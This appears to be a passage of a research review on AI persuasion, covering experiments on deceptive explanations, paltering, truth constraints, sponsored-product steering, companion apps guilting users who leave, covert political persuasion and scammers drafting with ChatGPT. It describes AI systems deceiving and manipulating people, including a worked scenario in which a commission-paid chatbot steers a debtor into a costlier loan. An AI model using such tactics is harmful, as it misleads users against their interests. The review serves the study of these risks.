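If *a* is 60, truthful persuasion changes 28.6% of answers and deceptive persuasion changes 5.7%. If *a* is 80, truthful persuasion changes 8.6% and deceptive persuasion changes 25.7%. The two are equal when *a* is about 71, so the raw percentages don't show which kind is stronger. Both kinds did work, since people were more accurate than those who took the quiz alone when Claude was truthful, and less accurate when it was deceptive.

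Claude also beat the human persuaders, by 3.5 percentage points when both were truthful and by 10.3 points when both were deceptive. When the humans argued for the right answer, people already chose it 85% of the time, which left Claude little room to do better. The larger gap under deception therefore doesn't show that Claude was especially good at deceiving.

Claude's influence faded over the ten questions, unlike that of the human persuaders. Liu and colleagues suggest that people complied less once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. If so, persuaders who give false information may lose influence in a longer relationship, even if this doesn't show up in a single conversation.

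### Reasons make a false verdict more convincing

Persuaders usually give reasons for their claims. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how much explanations add to an AI system's persuasiveness. Their 1,192 participants rated 20 statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true", read an AI system's verdict on each, and could then change their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the verdicts were deceptive.

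Deceptive verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with an explanation. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, though the two did not differ measurably in length, reading level or tone.

One headline in the experiment, for example, falsely reported that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation had said nothing about such an event. The deceptive one described a nationwide bus tour, with a campaign slogan and a stop in Raleigh. A person can invent as much detail as they like about a made-up event, but often has little to report when denying that it happened.

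Some of the trivia items are less trustworthy. In one printed example, the researchers treat the statement "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so participants who believed the "deceptive" explanation were right. The result for news headlines does not depend on such items. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports the same pattern among nearly 600 people who rated only headlines.

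Deceptive explanations had less influence on participants when they were logically invalid, meaning that the stated reason would not support the verdict even if it were true. This makes sense, because readers can judge whether a reason supports a conclusion just by thinking about it, but they need facts from elsewhere to judge whether the reason is true.

Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, where ten people thought aloud while reading deceptive arguments. The readers often distrusted particular details, such as a statistic, but accepted the overall story because it was coherent. In the main experiment, 602 people read arguments of about 250 to 300 words on topics such as self-driving cars and lab-grown meat. Each person saw arguments that used one of eight deceptive strategies, a combination of three strategies, or only facts.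 Manipulating information and exploiting uncertainty worked best, especially when the argument opposed what the reader already thought. Each group had only about 60 people, so the ranking of the strategies is less certain than the finding that some of them work.

The two experiments had different results on whether careful thinkers are safer. Both used the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Danry and colleagues found that a high score did not necessarily protect people. Yeo and colleagues found that people with low scores were more susceptible, but reported this for only two of the eight strategies.

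### Do people notice false claims?

False claims would persuade less well if they made people suspicious. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this suspicion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In total, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations, most of them with a persuader. The persuader could be an AI system, a member of the public, a professional fundraiser or a debater who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Most conversations were about UK policy, and afterwards people rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up".

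The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the suspicion rating was 0.05, so inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The number of claims seemed to matter more than their accuracy. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If only accurate claims changed people's minds, their number should have been the better predictor. The gap is only suggestive, though, because there were few groups and the two counts tend to rise together.

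Better evidence that volume matters comes from a test in which researchers held an AI system's messages to about the length and speed of human debaters' messages. This cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The system became 4.2 percentage points less persuasive and no longer beat debaters who had received coaching. Because its messages were also shorter and slower, the reduction in claims may not explain the whole drop.

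Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may persuade people a little more. A longer list may be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In all three cases, a false claim would work as well as a true one if nobody noticed it was false.

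Longer replies do not always persuade more. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, and removed features of a debunking conversation with an AI one at a time. Halving the length of the AI's replies made no substantial difference, and neither did telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. The effect weakened substantially only when the AI was told to argue without facts or reasoning. A few relevant facts may be enough for someone who has already said exactly why they believe a theory, but a persuader that knows less about its listener may need to try more arguments.

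People did not reliably think less of a model that had misled them. In the first conspiracy study, participants rated the strength of the arguments for their theory at 4.11 out of 5 on average, and the arguments against it at 3.84. They also found the model that promoted conspiracies more collaborative than the one that debunked them, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. The second study gave similar results. These ratings partly reflect agreement, since participants had chosen theories they half believed and the debunking model had to contradict them.

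However, in an analysis that pools the conspiracy studies, participants rated the debunking model slightly higher, by 0.23 standard deviations. Both results could be correct if the preference reversed in the later studies, which used a truthfulness instruction or newer models. The paper's abstract mentions only the higher ratings for the misleading model. The evidence supports the claim that people did not rate GPT-4o lower when it was deceptive, but it does not show that they generally prefer a deceptive AI.

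### Friendly wording and the habit of checking

A conversational style can make a chatbot's false information more credible. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try what they believed was a new AI health assistant, which gave them false information in either a more or a less conversational style. People put more trust in the more conversational version. The researchers' explanation is that the style weakened a common prejudice that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements.

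Some of the falsehoods were blatant, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Even this claim seemed more believable in a conversational style.

The experiment also tested ways to encourage checking. Some people saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before going on, some could click one if they wished, and the rest saw neither an icon nor a button. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of participants checked when they had the chance, but those who chose to may have been more sceptical to begin with.

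In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave chatbot users fact-checking tools and found that some always checked the chatbot's answers while others never did. A warmer chatbot led people to agree with more of its wrong answers. People who trust the chatbot most need a verification button, but it is likely to help them least because they see no reason to click it.

### When the persuader has to tell the truth

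In their third study, Costello and colleagues repeated the second but withdrew the model's permission to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. When the model argued for a conspiracy theory, belief rose by 4.55 points, compared with 11.9 in the second study. When it argued against one, belief fell by about 11 points, close to the earlier result.

The researchers recruited participants for the two studies separately, and those in the third study were about eleven years younger on average, so the comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups. But if the younger group had simply been harder to persuade, the debunking conversations should have lost their effect too.

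The constraint worked partly because the model stopped arguing for the theory. An earlier version of the paper, which put the average gain at 4.83 points, reports that this happened in about 15% of the conversations. The model often began by supporting the theory, then brought up accurate information and ended up arguing against it. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. If *x* is the average gain in the other conversations, then

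0.854*x* − 0.146 × 14.4 = 4.83, so *x* ≈ 8.1.

By this estimate, the constraint reduced persuasion by nearly 4 points even when the model kept to its task, and changing sides reduced it by about 3 more. The 8.1-point figure may be too high, because the model probably changed sides most often on the theories with the least evidence.

Costello and colleagues express the probability that an AI deceives someone as a product:

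P(deceives) = P(acts deceptively) × P(persuades, given that it acts deceptively).

The truth constraint made the model less likely to argue for the theory and weakened the arguments it did make.

They also conclude that some of the model's false claims were not accidental, since it could identify which ones to avoid when instructed to be truthful. This bears on whether a false claim is a deception or a hallucination. If the model had lacked the facts, telling it to be accurate should have helped much less. But it may also have avoided errors by making vaguer claims, which would not require identifying the specific claims that were false.

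### Misleading with true statements

Even under the truth constraint, the model raised belief in conspiracy theories. Its claims were about as accurate as the debunking model's (average scores of 90 and 91 out of 100 in the earlier version of the paper). Costello and colleagues think it was paltering, or misleading people with true statements. It could stress suspicious facts, leave out the context that explains them, or place two true claims side by side so they seemed connected.

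An AI model could argue that the Apollo 11 Moon landing was faked using only true statements. Its argument could include the facts that the United States was desperate to beat the Soviet Union, that the flag appears to ripple in the film, and that NASA probably erased the original recordings of the moonwalk. It would leave out the horizontal rod that held up the flag, the surviving broadcast copies of the film, and the reflectors on the Moon that scientists still bounce lasers off. A listener who reasons well from only the facts included could easily become more suspicious.

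Yeo and colleagues describe a palter that a model produced when asked whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. The model cited a study in which such meat cut greenhouse gas emissions by 82–87%, but didn't mention that reductions of this size are not yet technically possible. As with the $700 washing machine drum, checking each claim separately would not expose the deception.

It is unclear how much of the remaining 4.55 points came from paltering. With an average score of 90, some claims may have been false. Some of the theories also had real evidence in their favour, and a fair account of it might reasonably make an uncertain person more confident.

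In the most accurate quarter of the conversations that argued for a theory, belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the first three studies. This shows that a persuader can do well without many false claims, but again, these conversations may have been about the theories with the most truth in them.

Newer models differ widely in how often they make false claims when told to mislead. The fourth study, with 1,272 participants, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. All four had their developers' standard safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. When told to mislead, GPT-5.2 made false claims 3.6% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 88.6% of the time. Google upgraded the Gemini model during the study, so its figure may combine results from two versions.

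The measure covers only claims that support the model's assigned side and counts a claim as false if it scores below 40 out of 100. Accurate claims against the theory therefore can't explain GPT-5.2's low figure. The gap suggests that developers have a great deal of control over whether their models fabricate. But the 3.6% figure doesn't measure how often GPT-5.2 misleads people, because a true claim counts as true even if it is used to mislead.

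### Why permission to lie sometimes adds nothing

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, instructing a model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive. This seems hard to reconcile with the conspiracy studies, in which a model's effect fell by more than half when it was no longer allowed to fabricate information.

The most likely explanation is that the two sets of topics differ in how much true evidence is available, and that false claims add most to persuasion when little true evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose a persuader makes 20 claims in a conversation. On a question such as whether to raise a tax, it may have 30 true facts that favour its side, so it doesn't need to invent any. If it has to argue that the Moon landing was faked, it may have only 5. It can then invent the other 15, make a shorter case, or start mentioning facts that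 favour the other side, as GPT-4o sometimes did under the truth constraint.

The experiments also differed in how much falsehood they added or removed. Telling the model to fabricate hardly changed its accuracy, whereas the truth constraint raised the average accuracy score of the arguments for conspiracy theories from 77 to 90. An experiment that varied only the amount of true evidence available would distinguish between the two explanations.

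If the scarcity of persuasive true facts is what matters, truth constraints should most affect sales of things that people have little reason to buy. The repair plan costs the average customer far more than it saves her, so few true facts would persuade her to buy it. A chatbot that could neither invent facts nor leave out important ones would therefore sell fewer plans. The same constraints would hardly affect a shop with a good product.

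The evidence from elections is less clear. In the 2025 *Nature* paper *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues had models argue for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. The models persuaded mainly with facts and evidence, but some of their claims were inaccurate. In all three countries, models arguing for the candidate on the political right made more inaccurate claims.

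In the American experiment, the model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The model supporting Donald Trump, which was less accurate, moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Accuracy may not explain this gap, because the models talked to different voters, who may have differed in how firmly they had made up their minds. It is also unclear why the pro-Trump model was less accurate. The models may have had less true material for his side, or they may have learned from less accurate writing in support of it.

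### How long the effects last

Correction worked well in the conspiracy studies. After a model had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information, and its false claims were rebutted one by one in a second conversation. This lowered belief by 17.7 points in the first study, to about 6 points below where participants had started, and by 14.6 points in the second, also to below the starting level.

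The conditions for correction were close to ideal, because it came immediately and the model delivering it had access to the whole earlier conversation, including the persuader's instructions. Someone misled outside an experiment may never find out. The correction was also a debunking conversation, and such conversations lowered belief by about 12 points among people who had not been misled. Some of the drop was therefore probably new persuasion rather than a reversal of the first model's effect.

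The researchers corrected everyone they had misled, so their studies can't show how long a false belief would have lasted. The closest evidence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about UK policy. Among the people who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI systems had used both true and false claims, so these figures don't show whether opinions based on false claims fade faster.

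A belief that fades can still do lasting damage if the person acts on it first. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to a professional fundraiser or, in the control group, to a chatbot about something unrelated. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

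About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect. The experiment did not test falsehoods, and £1 is a small sum, but the money from the first round had already gone to the charity. Similarly, a customer who believes the four-in-ten breakdown rate only until checkout has still paid $90 for the plan.

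## Can a persuader with a hidden goal push people into choices against their interests?

A persuader with a hidden goal can often push people into choices against their interests in a single conversation about a decision they are about to make. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, chatbots with hidden goals moved people towards unsuitable products, unhealthy ways of handling a quarrel, and books that a sponsor wanted to sell. A chatbot that could only try to persuade people when its subject came up in ordinary use had far less influence, at least on political opinion.

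### Bad advice without a false statement

Suppose Dana owes $5,000 on a credit card that charges 24% interest a year, and asks the chatbot in a free budgeting app how to pay it off. She says she can afford $170 a month and wants to be out of debt as soon as possible. A credit union would lend her the money at 10% over three years, at $161 a month and $808 in total interest. Another lender charges 15% over five years, at $119 a month and $2,137 in total interest. The second lender pays the app a commission, and the chatbot's system prompt instructs it to direct users to that lender without mentioning the commission. If the chatbot succeeds, Dana will pay about $1,330 more than she would with the credit union loan and stay in debt two years longer.

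The chatbot first flatters Dana by telling her that many people avoid the problem for years and that facing it takes courage. It then asks how the debt has affected her, and she replies that she lies awake at night and hasn't told her husband.

In its next message, it lists the two loans, with the commission-paying lender first. It writes a warm paragraph about the $119 payment and the room this would leave in her budget. It gives the credit union one sentence and two cautions, that she would have to become a member and that she might wait a week for an answer.

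Dana asks which loan is cheaper overall. The chatbot replies that the total cost depends on how quickly a borrower repays, and that many people care most about the monthly payment. It then uses what she told it when it asked about her feelings, adding that a larger payment might be harder to keep from her husband.

She says she wants to sleep on it. The chatbot points out that her card charges interest every day and that she could settle the matter tonight. The card does charge daily interest, but another night would cost her about $3.30, so the urgency is false. She applies for the more expensive loan.

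Everything the chatbot told Dana could be true. It steered her by how it ordered the options, how much space it gave each one, and which worries it raised. It never gave her the two totals, which would have answered her question.

### Talking down the alternatives

Shops have an obvious reason to use such methods. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Their software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

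Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top, and 22.4% of them chose one. Others asked a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the chatbot merely displayed the sponsored book first, 26.8% chose it. When it also had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. If the search page shows what people would have chosen without persuasion, the chatbot diverted

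(61.2 − 22.4) / (100 − 22.4) = 50%

of those who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book. The five models did about equally well.

The persuading chatbots praised almost every sponsored book in superlatives. They described the other books in flat, unappealing terms or added caveats and warnings. Outright fabrication was rare, and only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the rest.

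Talking down the alternatives seems to have mattered most. Selective caveats were the best predictor that someone would choose a sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions of the other books and then by personalised recommendations. Superlatives did not predict people's choices, but nearly every conversation contained them, so there was little to compare. These are only correlations, because the chatbots chose their own tactics. For example, a hesitant customer might prompt a chatbot to add more caveats.

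It is less clear that the steering harmed anyone. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these books were on average as good as the others. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Most people took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. They can't have cared much which book they got, and such choices are presumably easy to steer.

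### When one option is clearly better

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave people choices that included harmful options. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations, either financial or emotional. The financial ones involved choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The emotional ones involved low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

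Every situation offered one good option and three harmful ones. For the purchases, the harmful options were a product that resembled a scam, one that exceeded the buyer's needs and budget, and one with a low initial price but expensive subscription fees. For the emotional problems, they were withdrawing, venting without trying to solve anything, and blaming oneself.

Participants rated the four options, discussed them for at least ten turns with one of three agents based on GPT-4o, and rated them again. The neutral agent was told to help. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of scoring points, with 100 for persuading the participant to favor a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third agent had the same goal plus a list of eleven manipulation tactics, including flattery, guilt and urgency.

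| Outcome | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: finished by favouring the good option | 48.4% | 14.9% | 15.8% |
| Emotional: shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: finished by favouring the good option | 65.8% | 36.9% | 39.8% |

The shifts include people who moved from one harmful option to another, who were not necessarily any worse off. The share who finished by favouring the good option avoids this problem. It adds together the people who kept that option and those who switched to it, and the hidden goal cut it from about 48% to 15% for purchases. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, which do not match its detailed results.)

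The list of tactics made no detectable difference to these decisions. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to influence people, but their experiment doesn't fully isolate the goal's effect. The agent without the list also received each participant's personality traits and instructions to consider the vulnerabilities that came with them. GPT-4o had presumably also learned many sales tactics from its training text. With only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the list.

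The agent that had the list mostly used its gentler tactics. In the financial conversations, about 30% of its replies associated the product with pleasure, 23% drew attention away from its drawbacks and 16% presented a drawback as an advantage. Only 4% contained invented evidence, 3% created urgency and 2% appealed to guilt.

Participants resisted more in the emotional situations than in the financial ones. Sabour and colleagues suggest that people trust machines more on matters involving numbers. The good option may also have been easier to recognise in the emotional situations, since participants rated it at about 7.2 out of 10 before those conversations and 6.4 before the financial ones. All the situations were imaginary, and people might take more care when spending their own money.

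### Guilt when the user says goodbye

Appeals to guilt were about twice as common in the emotional conversations, at 5% of replies. Guilt has a more obvious use in companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner and may earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how such apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, reply when a user tries to leave. A GPT model played the user. After the companion had answered four messages, the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and checked the reply for emotional manipulation.

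The manipulative replies used six tactics. Some hinted that the user would miss something by leaving. Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion, or pressured the user with questions. A companion that says it will be hurt may be claiming a feeling it doesn't have, which would be deception as well as pressure.

Because a model played the user, this test can't show whether real people stay longer after such a reply. It also can't show how the behaviour arose. A company might have asked for it in the system prompt, or trained the companion on the longest conversations. Staying a few more minutes matters little once, but a lonely user might face that choice every night.

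### Harmful and helpful hidden goals

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful and benign hidden goals among 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant chose an everyday question about work, money, privacy, health or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. They rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

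The harmful goals were to make users depend on the chatbot, put work before wellbeing, give up private information, spend money or adopt a particular worldview. The helpful goals were roughly the opposite, such as encouraging a lonely person to seek support offline. Agents with either kind of goal drew on the same set of tactics, including guilt, flattery and claims of scarcity.

Agents with harmful goals moved beliefs by about 10 points in the intended direction. Agents with helpful goals had no detectable effect, and agents without a hidden goal moved beliefs by 1.4 points on average.

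This doesn't mean that bad advice is inherently more persuasive. Shen and colleagues suggest that most people probably already agree that they need rest and friends, which leaves a helpful agent little room to change their minds. Testing this explanation would require comparing harmful and helpful goals on statements that people are equally unsure about.

Individual results also varied widely around the average. The standard deviation was above 20 points, so many people's beliefs hardly changed and some shifted in the opposite direction. The experiment measured what people believed, so it can't show whether anyone went on to overwork or overspend.

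Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people. Beliefs changed by an average of 15.8 points, compared with 15.7 points with GPT-4o. But these averages count changes in either direction and include the agents with no hidden goal, so they don't show that Gemini steers people towards harmful beliefs.

### What personal details add

Dana's chatbot used her secret against her, but the evidence on how much such details help a persuader is mixed. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, some agents received a profile of the participant's circumstances, personality and values. Among agents with a harmful goal, those with a profile moved beliefs by 10.4 points and those without one by 9.7, a difference that could easily be chance. The agents did use the profiles, since human raters scored a sample of their conversations at 3.8 out of 5 for personalisation, compared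 with 2.0 for agents without a profile. In the British political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal information also added less than half a point.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found a larger effect on decisions. They asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, using real company data with the names removed. Participants then discussed their rankings with GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again. The researchers had assigned the model one of the six possible rankings in rotation, regardless of what would suit the participant, and told it to present this ranking as its own judgement.

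For half the participants, the model connected every reply to a fact about them, such as their job, age or income. This raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, even though the model used the same evidence about the companies. The model also adapted its tone to the personalities of an independently chosen half of the participants, which had no reliable effect. In an exploratory analysis, less experienced investors appeared more susceptible to the model's advice.

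The average movement towards the model's ranking was modest. Rahman and colleagues measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company moved, so swapping two neighbouring companies counts as 2. Personal arguments raised the average movement from 0.98 to 1.48, equivalent to one extra swap for every four people. The arguments had no detectable effect on how likely people said they were to invest in the company the model favoured.

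The results may differ because all three companies were reasonable investments, so a small push could change how people ranked them. Changing a general belief about work or friendship may take a bigger push. The instructions to GPT-5.4 also required a personal connection in every reply, which may have made the personalisation stronger.

Since no ranking was wrong, the experiment can't show that anyone made a harmful choice. It does show that a personal argument is little evidence that the advice suits the person. The model used facts about a participant's life to defend whichever of the six rankings the researchers had assigned it, and it would have used the same facts to defend any of the others.

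### Do people notice?

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, participants could tell when the model was using information about them, and they said it had influenced them more. But they did not rate the model detectably higher on correctness, trustworthiness, intelligence or likeability than participants who heard general arguments did. A company that monitored only these ratings would therefore have missed the change in its users' decisions.

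People also tended to like the agents that steered them towards harmful options. Among Sabour and colleagues' participants who discussed purchases, 87% of those who talked to the agent with a hidden goal found it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral agent. When asked for their overall impressions, 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% for the agent with the list of tactics. This difference could be chance, but the tactics may have made the agent's motive easier to notice without making the agent more effective. In the emotional conversations, fewer than 10% of each group mentioned such signs.

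Salvi and colleagues asked their book buyers whether the system had favoured any products and, if so, which ones. They also tested two more versions of the persuading chatbot, one with a warning and "Sponsored" labels and one that was told to hide its intent. The detection score below is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

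| How sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Top of a search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Shown first by a chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22% of people who talked to the ordinary persuading chatbot noticed any bias, but those who did identified which books it favoured with an average accuracy of 80%.

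The warning and labels lowered the rate of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The margins of error are also consistent with a real reduction of up to about 12 points, so the experiment doesn't show that labels are useless. More than half of people followed the chatbot's advice after a warning that it would promote certain books. The chatbots sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

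The chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its intent. It personalised its praise less and gave the other books fuller descriptions, and the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by about 20 percentage points. That share was still nearly twice as high as with the search page.

After the choice, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the $1 again. In each group that had talked to a persuading chatbot, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Only about a third had kept it at first, so roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. The share hardly changed in the search group.

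### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments on advice and shopping, people were already discussing the topic the persuader wanted to influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built a general-purpose assistant and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to it, the researchers randomly divided them into groups for another eight weeks.

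In one group, the assistant argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could without arousing suspicion. Everyone else used an unmodified assistant. At the end, some of the people who had used the unmodified assistant had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view on basic income. All the other participants chatted about autumn.

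The researchers then treated support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, covert argument had a barely detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

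The covert assistant seldom had a chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and by the end 40% of the people in its group had never encountered the subject. Only a third had encountered it after the first five weeks, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the app for all groups.

When basic income came up in a covert conversation, the sentences that named it totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People in the covert group had between two and three such conversations on average, so a typical participant read roughly 130 words about basic income in eight weeks, less than the open chatbot gave in one conversation.

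The rarity of covert remarks explains only part of the gap. Adjusting for the people who never heard the argument doubles the covert effect to 0.068 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Timing probably explains some of the rest, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert remark could be weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the adjusted effect was 0.14. These people were not a random group, so this is only weak evidence that timing matters.

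People whose habits gave the assistant more chances to bring up its case heard more than twice as many covert arguments as those whose habits gave it few, but they were not measurably more persuaded. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that brief mentions have little effect. The average effect may instead have been too small for the experiment to detect differences between groups.

Weak models do not explain the small effect, because the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, had large effects in a separate test where they argued about basic income in a single dedicated conversation. Before the main experiment, the researchers also paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was similarly instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. This moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. An assistant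 with a hidden goal can evidently shift opinions when people spend a conversation on the subject.

A company could make its assistant raise politics more often, but users might notice. Even with these cautious instructions, people in the covert group found the assistant slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, though they did not use it less during the experiment. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots showed a similar trade-off between influence and concealment.

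Other features of the experiment could lead it to underestimate or overestimate what a company could do. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could also train the model to persuade. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content. On the other hand, the researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

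### Why a purchase may be easier to steer than a political view

Most of the difference between the political and shopping results seems to come from the circumstances, rather than from people defending their political views better than their shopping choices. Opinions on basic income moved readily, by 21 points, once people were discussing it with a chatbot that argued well.

Shoppers bring up the subject themselves. Dana asked about loans, so the chatbot could spend the whole conversation on them. People bring up politics much less often. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that, in the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

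A shopping assistant is also there when the person decides, so it can still make the sale if its influence fades soon afterwards. But if a chatbot changes someone's opinion in spring, the change has to last until autumn to affect their vote in an election then. Most of the effect may have faded by that time, as it did among Hackenburg and colleagues' participants.

The assistant may also be a shopper's only source of information about the alternatives, so it can easily make them seem worse than they are. Salvi and colleagues asked their participants not to look up the books online, so their results may overstate how much a chatbot could sway a customer who reads reviews. Voters usually hear about rival candidates and policies from many other sources.

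It is unclear how much these results depend on the stakes. Most people who chose the books valued them at less than a dollar, and Sabour and colleagues' products were imaginary. Neither experiment involved an expensive purchase about which people already had strong preferences. Such a purchase might be as hard to influence as a firm political opinion, even if the persuader is present when people decide.

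The two cases also differ in who bears the harm. Dana bears the whole $1,330 loss herself and could in principle discover it by adding up her payments. A 1-point shift in opinion may not noticeably harm any individual voter, but it could change the result of a close election.

Some political decisions are more like Dana's than like an opinion about basic income. A voter who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar local race on the way to the polling station has raised the subject herself and is about to act. She may also know only what the chatbot tells her about the candidates.

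## What has happened outside the laboratory?

Criminals have used language models to win the trust of people they meant to rob. A companion chatbot told a confused man that it was a real woman waiting for him in New York. Researchers ran bots that posed as abuse survivors in an online debate. The evidence of what the systems wrote is often good, but the evidence of how much harm their words caused is weaker, and it can't show how common such harm is.

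### Romance fraud

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks or months and then steers them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in or around the compounds in Southeast Asia that run these scams. Most of the workers had been trafficked and forced to take part. The other insiders included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

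The work has three stages. Workers first send large numbers of messages, such as texts that appear meant for someone else, and look for people who have money and seem lonely. They then pose as someone attractive and successful, and talk to the target every day. Once the target trusts them, senior staff take over and introduce a fraudulent investment site. The site shows false profits and often allows a small withdrawal, which makes it look genuine. The staff then press the target to invest more. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages.

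Language models are now an everyday tool in this work. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards, and all of them reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers use it to translate messages, make drafts sound as if an upper-class professional wrote them, and write replies to victims.

The scam syndicate sets the goal, and almost everything the victim learns about the supposed friend is fabricated. But a person usually still decides what to send, so the model mostly drafts messages for that person rather than persuading the victim on its own. No insider described a scam that a model ran from start to finish. The main obstacle to full automation was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than using a model.

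These interviews are good evidence that scammers use language models, but weaker evidence of how many do. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so 34 out of 34 doesn't mean that every compound uses ChatGPT.

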